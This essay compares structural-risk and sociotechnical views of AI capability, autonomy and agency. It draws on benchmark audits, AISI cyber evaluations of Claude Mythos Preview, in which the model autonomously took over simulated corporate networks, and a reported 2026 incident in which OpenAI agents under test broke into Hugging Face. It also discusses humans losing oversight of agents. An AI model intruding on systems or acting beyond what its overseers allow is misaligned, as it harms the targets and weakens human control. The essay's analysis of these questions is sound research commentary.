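# Assumptions about AI capability and autonomy: where structural-risk researchers and sociotechnical critics disagree

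## The two groups and the question between them

Structural-risk researchers and sociotechnical critics both study the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do to society. Both look for its causes in institutions, examining what firms compete for, what governments reward, and who has the power to refuse. The structural-risk researchers come mostly from AI governance and AI safety, fields that developed in response to the prospect of much more powerful systems. The critics come from law, sociology, linguistics, and science and technology studies, and many publish in AI ethics. The two groups disagree about what present systems can do, how much further the technology will advance, and whether it makes sense to speak of an AI system as acting at all.

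### Accidents, misuse and structure

Structural risk is risk that arises from how AI changes incentives and relations among people and institutions, rather than from one accident or one malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) arrived at the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* by criticizing how most analysts at the time sorted dangers into misuse and accident. Misuse meant that someone uses AI to do harm, such as a forger who makes a fake video of a politician. Accident meant that a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when the chain of causes often runs much further back.

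Zwetsloot and Dafoe's everyday example is a crash in early 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, which would make the death an ordinary accident. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that better engineers might have helped, but argue that they would have faced the same pressures.

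That thought about replacements can be used to test where a danger comes from. If the danger would fall much were one bad actor's motives different or one engineer more careful, misuse or accident describes the case well enough. If it would stay about the same, the cause lies in the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

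At Uber, existing pressures made a technology dangerous, but a technology can also create such pressures. Before the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced European governments to decide on mobilisation quickly and all at once. On one prominent reading, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though every train ran as its designers intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. Their comparable AI example concerns nuclear deterrence. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and missiles, a state that feared losing its power to retaliate might escalate early in a crisis. This scenario requires only that AI track weapons well, or perhaps only that a government believe it does, and no AI system has to malfunction, fire anything or pursue a goal of its own.

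People who use the word "structural" disagree about what it implies about blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), Rohin Shah remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. "Structural" suggested to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Sociotechnical critics care a good deal about naming the responsible party, so they have reason to distrust a word that can suggest there isn't one.

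### The sociotechnical critique

Sociotechnical critics hold that nobody can understand an AI system's effects apart from the people, organisations and power relations around it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) applied this view to fair machine learning, a branch of computer science that develops prediction software intended to treat people fairly. Researchers in that field usually define fairness mathematically, as a property of a model with its inputs and outputs, and leave out the surroundings. Computer scientists call this abstraction, and it is one of the first techniques they learn. Selbst and colleagues think it is an error here because fairness belongs to a court or a system of employment, not to the tool used inside it.

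Some risk scores predict whether a defendant released before trial will fail to return to court. The developer of such a score may guarantee that, at given cut-offs for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity in treatment stays below a certain percentage. But a judge decides whether to release the defendant after reading the score, and judges follow such scores unevenly. If a judge accepts the recommendation only some of the time, the effective cut-off differs from the one in the guarantee. If she also overrides it more readily for some defendants than for others, the guarantee may provide no protection, even though the software works as specified.

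Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, and they describe four more. Designers reuse a tool in a setting where its assumptions fail (portability). They mistake a formula for the whole meaning of a contested idea (formalism), or overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it (ripple effect). They may also never ask whether the problem called for technology (solutionism). The ripple effect includes changes in power, as when managers buy monitoring software and tighten their control over subordinates. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, the machines became a resource in an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians.

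### What the groups share

Each example could also illustrate the other group's point. An engineer who examined only Uber's vision software would have fallen into the framing trap, and an elected judge who relies on a score because voters are watching is responding to an incentive, as Uber's engineers did.

Both groups also doubt that repairing individual models is enough. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that technical investment in general is not enough, and call for regulation, liability rules, international norms, and more social scientists and historians working on the subject. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their labour and judgement, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions will not be enough. Selbst and colleagues want designers to include at least one social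 element, such as an institution or a human decision, in whatever they model, and sometimes to build nothing. The two groups still differ in emphasis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly picture competent, well-meaning people under pressure and see coordination as the remedy, while Selbst and colleagues more often ask who already holds power and who has no say in what counts as a solution.

The nearest available measurements suggest that the two groups seldom work together, despite having this much in common. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, traced co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model grade some 3,500 papers and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged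 from the other field. The second figure probably overstates the hostility, since a paper on bias in hiring software may have no reason to mention existential risk. Neither study sorted authors by their views on structure, so both measure the divide only indirectly.

### Positions within each group

Structural-risk researchers differ mainly in how much they expect AI to be able to do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 list includes monopoly, job losses and the erosion of privacy, which require only that AI be useful and widespread. Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 scenario involves machines that outcompete people in almost every role in society. A reader can therefore take the list seriously and still reject the scenario.

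The critics vary more. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, deny the capability. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that could do most human work) a vague term that refers to no imminent technology and helps executives avoid accountability. Bender said in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview about the pair's book, that companies are selling something that clearly cannot work as they claim. In another interview, El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said the prophets of doom and the prophets of utopia tell the same story about all-powerful machines. This is the charge of hype, meaning claims about a technology that exceed the evidence and are usually made by those who profit from belief in them. The charge also applies to structural-risk researchers,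 at least those who reason from very powerful systems.

Some people in AI safety attribute Bender and Hanna's position to the whole field of AI ethics and dismiss its members as "AI capability deniers". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count that among the oversimplifications that keep the fields apart, and Selbst and colleagues are a counterexample. They describe themselves as invested in fair machine learning and want to reform it. Their argument about the judge is just as strong if the score predicts well. They accept that such tools can be useful, but object to the claims developers make about them and to how few people have a say in designing them.

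Objections to how people describe AI can also be independent of claims about how well it performs. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) reject words such as "reasoning", and sentences that present the system as the one acting, because such language obscures the people who build and use it. They add that even performing a task flawlessly would not make a system intelligent. A better model would therefore not answer Bender on this point, though it might affect her other arguments.

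Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, starts from what AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps towards a given goal, can already do. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risk to people rises as they give up more control to an agent. They oppose building systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits, and view agents that leave people some control more favourably. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add that long use of AI wears down the attention and skill people need to supervise it. The 2026 paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, but a structural-risk researcher could agree with most of it.

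Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, belong only partly to the critics' group. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades. They share the critics' concern with inequality, surveillance and concentrated power, and trace such risks to "the current path of capitalism". Yet they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with Bender and Hanna's view. They also trust markets and regulators to keep AI under control more than most structural-risk researchers do.

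### Five assumptions, and what would remain without them

Writers on both sides tend to conflate several things that can vary separately. Capability is what a system can do at a stated level of reliability and cost. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving or checking each step, so a mediocre program that runs unattended all night is more autonomous than a brilliant one that waits for permission. Agency means having goals of one's own and acting on them. Whether AI systems have agency is disputed, and Mitchell and colleagues, who worry about autonomy, doubt that they do. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend. Kulveit and colleagues use the word in this sense, but also apply it to institutions that produce outcomes people do not want. Adoption is a person's or a firm's decision to use a technology, while diffusion is the wider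 process by which its use spreads through organisations and daily life.

Suppose somebody could settle all five, for present systems and those of the next few decades. How much structural-risk researchers and sociotechnical critics would still disagree about depends on what kind of disagreement they have now.

The two groups make different forecasts about what will happen and when. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at all levels to face pressure "soon" to reduce human involvement, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change. Waiting would resolve this disagreement, and good data on adoption might resolve some of it earlier.

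The causal disagreement is over whether competition weakens or strengthens human control of AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms which keep strict human oversight will lose ground to firms which do not. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. But they concede that a rule requiring human approval of every action would either decay into rubber-stamping or lose out to something less safe, so the gap is narrower than it looks. They put their hopes in auditing, monitoring and other lighter controls. Both sides cite Uber's self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how competition led engineers to disable a brake. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Uber later had to sell the unit, and count lax safety among the reasons. Both accounts can be true, but the market penalty came after a death.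 Such a penalty is less reassuring where the first failure could be enormous, or where, as Narayanan and Kapoor say of social media, nobody can easily trace the harm to a product.

A framing disagreement is about definitions, values, admissible evidence or whom to hold responsible, and it would remain even if both sides agreed on forecasts and causes. (It is unrelated to the framing trap.) In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, as OpenAI later reported. Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru responded in an article for MIT Technology Review. Its Turkish version, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, cites security experts who see the incident more as negligence than as models out of control, because OpenAI had not applied basic, established security practices. A structural-risk researcher could accept every detail of that and still prefer to speak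 of a race among laboratories, in which one firm's carelessness is a symptom. Whether to focus on the company or the race is a matter of framing, but the example also raises the causal question of whether a more careful OpenAI would have fallen behind.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay on the alarm that followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation in 2026, argues that the real counter-argument to predictions of catastrophe is about framing, not numbers or probabilities. If that is right, better forecasts will change few critics' minds. One way to test this is to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. For example, a critic who would worry about gradual disempowerment if shown firms handing over decisions wholesale has a crux about adoption, while one who would still object to the term whatever the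 firms did disagrees about framing.

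## Capability, and the charge that claims about it are hype

People who argue about what AI can do often mean different things by "capability". Some mean a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test problems that a system gets right. Others mean that a system performs a real task reliably, whatever input it receives. A manager is more likely to ask whether the organisation is better off with the system after paying for it and for someone to check its output. Much of the public argument is about whether a system could take over everything a worker does, which is a more demanding standard still.

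Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, described a small case as the guest of Bender and Hanna in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), an episode of their podcast. When she files her expenses, she uploads a receipt, and software sold as AI fills in the restaurant, the amount and the date. Suppose, for illustration, that the software reads 98% of such entries correctly on a standard test. A month's report with twenty receipts has sixty entries. If the errors are independent, the chance that all sixty are right is 0.98^60, or about 30%, so the software produces a faulty report in most months. Her employer may still want it, since checking entries is quicker than typing them. But Maréchal also mentors people, negotiates, and writes for readers whose assumptions she has to work out, and even a perfect score on receipts would not bring the software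 closer to doing any of these.

A receipt reader is a narrow tool, so its limits don't show that a general-purpose model could never do more of her job, but they do show that a score alone can't settle whether it could. A worker losing a job doesn't prove that a machine can do it, either. Bender (2026) reports in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that translators had less and less work after ChatGPT appeared. Some of the work that replaced it was correcting machine translations, which pays less and is not correspondingly easier.

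### Who profits, and who checks

The hype argument draws on gaps of this kind. People who announce powerful AI profit when others believe in it. Their evidence is often weak, or nobody outside the company has checked it, so everyone else should discount their claims.

Hardly anyone disputes that the profit motive encourages hype about AI. Bender traces this motive back to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. He needed a label that would cover a mix of problems and appeal to a funder, and she says it was a marketing term even then. She cites figures showing that global investment in AI had reached $252.3 billion by 2024. Hanna and Bender also mention a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. The title of their book, *The AI Con* (2025), refers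 to the same motive. Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* quotes their definition of a con as "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". When Anthropic made its stock-market debut in November 2026, KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) reported Bender's worry that the new capital would buy influence over government officials.

The argument that the evidence is weak grew out of two earlier papers. In "Stochastic Parrots" (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell described large language models as systems that reproduce statistically likely patterns from their training text. They asked whether such models could be too big, given what they cost to train and the biases they absorb. They also warned that readers would take fluent text for the product of a mind. The paper gave critics a reason to distrust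 impressive conversation, but its main concern was harm, much of which would remain even if the models performed well.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, directly examines whether AI systems work. In Bender's summary, the paper finds that most work on AI, including ethics research and regulatory proposals, assumes that the systems function as claimed, and that the evidence does not generally support this assumption. Raji and colleagues built a taxonomy of failures from a database of documented cases. Some systems attempt tasks that are impossible in principle or in practice. Others are badly engineered, or fail in ordinary use, under attack, or when users do something unexpected. The last category is communication failures, in which the seller overstates or falsifies what the system does, making all the other failures more dangerous.

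A collection of failures can show how systems fail, but not how often, because nobody files a report when software works. The collection also covers very different products. Bender rightly complains that the word "AI" lumps together protein-structure prediction, chess programs, chatbots and software that claims to recognise criminals from their faces, so that salespeople can use the success of one to promote another. Guillaud (2025), in *IA, la grande escroquerie*, a French review of *The AI Con*, repeats the book's observation that calculators beat people at arithmetic but nobody sells them as AI. Sceptics make a similar mistake to the salespeople if they treat the failure of the face software as evidence about a language model.

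Bender also objects to companies inferring a general ability, such as reasoning, from benchmark results on a finite set of questions. She argues that this inference is unjustified without a theory of how the system arrives at its answers, because the system may be doing something quite different from what the testers suppose. Researchers have made this mistake before, treating the size of an image collection or the variety of tasks in a language test as a stand-in for general understanding. Her objection is strong against calling the ability "reasoning", but weaker against a claim that the system can do the task. If a system keeps passing new and varied versions of a task, there is some reason to expect it to pass the next one, however it works inside.

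Gebru and Bender give a more recent example from mathematics. OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved problems on which nobody had made progress for at least ten years. Mathematicians were astonished, then looked more closely and found the results less new than they had seemed. Some accused the company of plagiarism. Hundreds signed a statement that the industry has a strong commercial motive to exaggerate, and asked policymakers to consult experts rather than rely on press releases. The checking weakened OpenAI's claim, but finding and reworking obscure results still takes some capability, and the charge of plagiarism is partly about credit.

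### What follows from a self-serving claim

If a company would announce a breakthrough whether or not it had made one, the announcement gives listeners almost no reason to change their beliefs about the claim. It isn't evidence that the claim is false. The company's self-interest doesn't affect what its system can do. Similarly, the critics' financial interest in selling a book isn't evidence that their claims are false.

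In practice, announcements are slightly stronger evidence than this, depending on how easily someone could show that the company is wrong. Outsiders can test a claim such as "Our model completed this attack on this network." Claiming that "AGI is near" is much safer because, as Hanna and Bender point out, the people raising the money also choose the definition. The hype argument therefore justifies strong skepticism about vague claims and milder skepticism about specific ones, though people who use it often draw a more sweeping conclusion.

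A claim can also be hype when someone makes it and later turn out to be true, since the evidence may arrive afterwards.

Some critics' objections to hype don't depend on the claims being false. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Ben Green (2026) of the University of Michigan argues that most accounts of hype are wrong to treat inaccuracy as the problem and better public understanding of the technology as the remedy. He objects to hype because it helps to concentrate money and power in the industry, spread AI across sectors, and deny the public a say in where the technology goes. He favors political opposition over teaching people how models work. On this view, an accurate forecast of powerful AI could do the same damage as an inflated one, and an independent test confirming a claimed capability would not answer his objection.

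### Understanding a task and doing it

Bender's best-known claim is that language models do not understand. Bender (2024) starts from the idea that a language is a system of signs, each pairing a form, such as a written word, with a meaning. Language models train only on the forms. Bender argues that they cannot learn what is absent from their training data, so they have no access to meaning, and that readers supply the sense they find in the output.

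Her historical evidence for that last step is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions, swapping "you" for "I" and adding stock phrases. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. People habitually attribute a mind to a chatbot, so conversation with one is poor evidence that it has a mind.

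None of this settles what work a model can do. A model's lack of understanding rules it out for a job only if the job requires understanding, and Bender's own example shows how uncertain that is. In "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the protestors, and a French translation may need a different pronoun. Bender says that getting this right in general takes an understanding of the text and some knowledge of society, but she allows that a program can approximate it from surface patterns. Testing is needed to find out how good the approximation is and how good a given client needs it to be. She also says that the performance of language software is often limited by its lack of a general model of the world, and results can count against that claim.

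Gebru and Bender explain why recent progress has been concentrated in programming and mathematics. In both fields a computer can check a proposed answer, so companies can tune their models on enormous numbers of attempts without paying people to mark each one. Gebru and Bender intend this to deflate claims about AI capability, and it does give a reason not to expect the same progress in mentoring or diplomacy. But it also complicates the older argument that language models learn only from the forms of words, because a model tuned on whether its code runs has learned from something else as well. A defender of that argument could reply that a pass mark isn't meaning either, which may be right even if the model writes working code.

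On the podcast, Bender described AI agents as text generators that somebody has connected to other software, resulting in "random actions taken in the world". If the actions were random, agents would fail at any task that needed many correct steps in a row.

### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, provides a fair test of the charge that capability claims are hype. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that the company considered the model so dangerous in the hands of attackers that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Commentators asked why a company would advertise its product by frightening people. Bender told the BBC that such talk belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,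 Faculty Associate says* (2026) reported in May.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that sells no models, ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, taking over the whole network in three of ten attempts.

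The results published in May were higher. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports six successes in ten attempts on the corporate network, and three in ten on a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on the corporate network in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck, but luck can't explain completing 32 steps even once, so "random actions" is the wrong description of what these agents did.

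These results substantiate Anthropic's claim that the model was markedly better at attacking computer systems than its predecessors. They do not settle the company's more alarming claims. The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, and AISI says its evidence does not show how models would perform against a defended company. Bender was also describing a pattern, which one case cannot refute. Still, a reader who took her remark as a reason to expect little from Mythos Preview would have been wrong.

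Epoch AI sets out the case of other sceptics, who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a reasonable point against Anthropic's alarm and against the idea that its model was unique, but it doesn't show that either model is weak. Whether a catastrophe follows a launch also depends on who has access, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

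In these tests too, a model can be capable in one of the four senses but not in another. The 73% is a benchmark score. Three successes in ten attempts would be far too unreliable for payroll work, but an attacker needs to get in only once. If the attempts were independent, ten of them at 30% each would give a 97% chance of at least one success, although in a real network the failures might alert somebody. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* comes closer to testing usefulness, because it describes having models look for security mistakes in the cloud system AISI uses for its own research. On replacing workers, Anthropic's own report on Mythos Preview has a section of examples in which the model falls short of the company's research scientists and engineers. This admission deserves more credit than a boast, because the company has less reason to invent it.

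### Task length and reliability

AISI also measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubles every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which amounts to nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether this is the start of a faster trend.

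The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model runs for two hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in two hours.

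A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. In simplified form, the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness of the decline. Setting p to 0.8 gives a horizon of h / 4^(1/k). METR fits k separately for each model, but if k were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of sixteen hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours. With a gentler slope, the 80% horizon would be shorter. Similarly, AISI's result of six successes in ten on the corporate network would pass a 50% standard but fail an 80% one. Even 80% is far below what most employers would accept from somebody working unsupervised.

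In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, and warned that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The critics are right that the evidence is weak at this point, but it is weak because METR has too few tasks that are long enough, which is no reason to think the true figure is low.

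The critics have a better case with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults from open-source software. A model writes a repair, and automatic tests check whether it works. Companies quoted their scores on it for years. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

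The two defects bias scores in opposite directions, since tests that reject correct work lower a model's score and problems it has already seen raise it. They can also combine. A model that has memorized the original repair may pass a test that would fail a model new to the problem that wrote a different but equally good repair. The old scores were therefore unreliable measures of skill, much as one would expect from Bender's objection to benchmarks, but the audit doesn't show that the models were worse programmers than their scores implied. The company that published the defects also had a commercial interest in defending high scores.

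### Critics who accept that the systems work

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, thinks critics should stop relying on AI's failures to make their case. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) grants that recent agents can write code and keep rewriting it until it works, and that the improvements are real. Salvaggio expected both more hype and real advances as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly prepared to sell shares. He extends the "stochastic parrot" metaphor to agent systems, describing them as flocks of language models that pass output to one another, with no more understanding or accountability than a single model.

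His objections concern what happens when such systems are useful enough to rely on. He thinks language models will always produce some falsehoods, so people become more likely to trust them with the wrong task as their reputation for reliability grows. The models also produce software faster than anyone can review it. In one of his examples, a household finance program contains a fixed value that suits the single man who made it but causes overdraft fees for a single mother who borrows it. In another, a small town's home-made rubbish collection schedule sends its requests to a spreadsheet that it deletes every night. Both programs might look fine to the person who commissioned them. Better models would probably make such errors rarer, but they would also encourage more people to commission software that nobody reviews.

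Salvaggio harshly criticizes the memes of chatbot blunders that critics share with one another. If the technology were useless, he says, critics would only have to wait for the industry to collapse. But he goes too far when he writes that "Systems that don't work would pose no threat to labor". KIRO 7 quotes Bender on workers who lose their jobs "because their boss says a machine can do their job", which can happen even if the boss is wrong.

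## Autonomy and agency in AI systems

The models that completed AISI's simulated attack worked through 32 steps without help, and people usually call such systems autonomous agents. The term may mean only that a system runs for long stretches without anyone checking it. It may also mean that the system has authority to act, for instance to spend money or change files. Some people mean that it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, trying another route when one fails. Others mean that it has goals of its own and can bear responsibility for what it does. A thermostat, a trading algorithm and a coding agent (a program that writes, runs and corrects software on request) differ on these points.

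| System | Runs unchecked for long stretches | Has authority to act | Behaves as if pursuing a goal | Has goals of its own and can bear responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Yes, for years | Yes, over one boiler | Barely | No |
| Trading algorithm | Yes, for thousands of trades | Yes, over the firm's money up to a limit | Depends on the design | No |
| Coding agent | Often, for minutes or hours | As much as the user permits | Yes | Goals disputed, responsibility no |

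Describing a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees adds little to what its wiring diagram explains, because the thermostat has only one response. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signaling for heat.

If a trading algorithm sells whenever a price falls below a set level, assuming that it "wants" profit adds little to a prediction of what it will do. The assumption is more useful if developers trained the algorithm to make as much profit as possible and left it to find out how, because it then helps to predict the algorithm's behavior, including tactics that the developers never thought of. The firm using the algorithm bears the losses in either case.

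Coding agents are the clearest case of goal-seeking behaviour. An agent told to make a failing test pass may rewrite a function, run the test again, and then look for the fault somewhere else. Its METR time horizon does not measure how long it can do this unattended. The agent's authority is what the user has permitted it to do, which can be much less than what it has access to. If the user has left a banking password in the project folder, the agent has access to the account but no authority to use it.

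Having goals and being responsible are also separate, although people often attribute them together. A dog has goals of its own, but its owner is held responsible when it bites a visitor. A court can hold a company responsible without first deciding whether companies have goals. Even proof that an AI system had goals of its own would not settle who should be held responsible for what it did.

### Agency as a status that people grant

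In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status people grant to one another, and occasionally to things, rather than a property of an individual system. Agency, they say, makes no sense apart from accountability. If you treat a colleague as an agent, you expect her to explain her actions, may blame her for them, and hold her to her promises. On this view, a model contains no quantity of agency to measure, and the common claim that AI systems have "increasing agency" is nonsense.

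They trace the mistake to the history of AI research. Few researchers took much interest in software agents until the 1990s, when the World Wide Web began to overwhelm its users and some researchers proposed digital assistants to help them. In 1997 Jeffrey Bradshaw's introduction to the field described two ways of deciding what counts as an agent. One leaves the question to the observer, so people may disagree about whether the same agent is intelligent. The other lists properties that the program must have, such as autonomy. According to Bradshaw, many researchers found the list more acceptable.

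Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions from that decade with an account of agency by the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide it into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose, and foresee how others will react. Accountability covers praise and blame, the right to act, and the duty to act. All six definitions include control and design. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes foresight or any kind of accountability, since he expects an agent to return favours.

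Engineers dropped accountability from the meaning of "agent". This isn't necessarily an error, since physicists also use "work" in a sense that has nothing to do with wages. But the technical term can mislead people outside the field, who assume it has its ordinary meaning. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", where companies could escape liability for what their products do if the law ever recognised AI agents as persons.

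Their social-scientific evidence concerns how people decide who or what is an agent. In some languages, including Samoan, grammar can give anthropologists clues about whom speakers treat as agents. In a recent experiment with ChatGPT, some participants regarded it as an agent and others did not. California has granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate, and it can revoke a permit overnight without any change to the software.

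Timaite and Castelle suggest asking people who use AI agents whether they would blame one for a failure, whether it could truly answer for its actions, and whether they would give it a present and expect one back. They think these questions still sound absurd. A model does not learn from being scolded, and the explanation it produces afterwards may have little to do with what caused the action.

This argument is persuasive about responsibility, but it is little help to an engineer deciding how strong a barrier to build. How a program responds to a barrier doesn't depend on whether people treat it as a person. Half of the framework that Timaite and Castelle borrow consists of capacities, which an engineer could investigate without deciding who is to blame.

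### Degrees of agency

Their first example of the error is a paper by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. David Krueger, one of its authors, later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the paper addresses researchers in fairness and accountability and raises many of the same concerns they do. It names four characteristics and treats a system as more agentic the more of them it has, especially in combination, rather than defining agency as all-or-nothing.

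Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it is designed or trained to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

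Chan and colleagues illustrate agency with a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, reads the papers and decides what to include. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the searching, reading and selecting itself. The user no longer has to specify which papers matter, but also loses the ability to do so. By contrast, many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but their actions affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but not agentic. The scheme has no rule for weighing the characteristics of agency against one another, so it can't be used to determine whether a trading algorithm that acts instantly has more agency than a coding agent that plans at length but waits for approval.

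They chose the word "agency" to oppose the view that developers have full control over what their systems do. Like critics who call AI agency a myth, they accept that talk of it can hide the people who build and run the systems, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that anyone who thinks a machine cannot have agency will not notice when people are giving up their own.

In their account, none of this moves responsibility away from people. An employer who hires carelessly can be liable for harm an employee does, even though the employee is clearly an agent. They also call for attention to the economic incentives and company culture behind a developer's choices, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

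The two papers therefore agree that people should answer for what today's systems do. They disagree about whether talk of machine agency will help those people avoid responsibility. That question is partly empirical, and both papers cite relevant research. Chan and colleagues mention a survey in which respondents mostly placed moral responsibility on a robot's developers. Timaite and Castelle mention experiments suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people look for another person to hold accountable. Both findings suggest that the public does not easily shift blame to machines, though a survey about fictional robots can't predict whether a company's lawyers could do so in court.

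### A scale of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues avoid relying on the concept of "agency" because philosophers usually explain it in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states, which nobody has shown AI systems to have. They prefer the term "autonomy" and rank systems by who controls what the program does next.

At the lowest of the five levels, the program only displays the model's text. At the second, the model chooses between routes that a person has written, such as sending a customer's complaint to billing or to repairs. At the third, the model chooses which tool to use and what to enter into it. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides which step comes next and when to stop, though people still determine which tools are available. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, and the system has control.

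Mitchell and colleagues argue against the top level of autonomy by examining 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness. They find that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. At the lower four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may create breaches that its developers did not foresee. The paper also describes a Cold War false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error only by comparing separate warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify giving up such checks.

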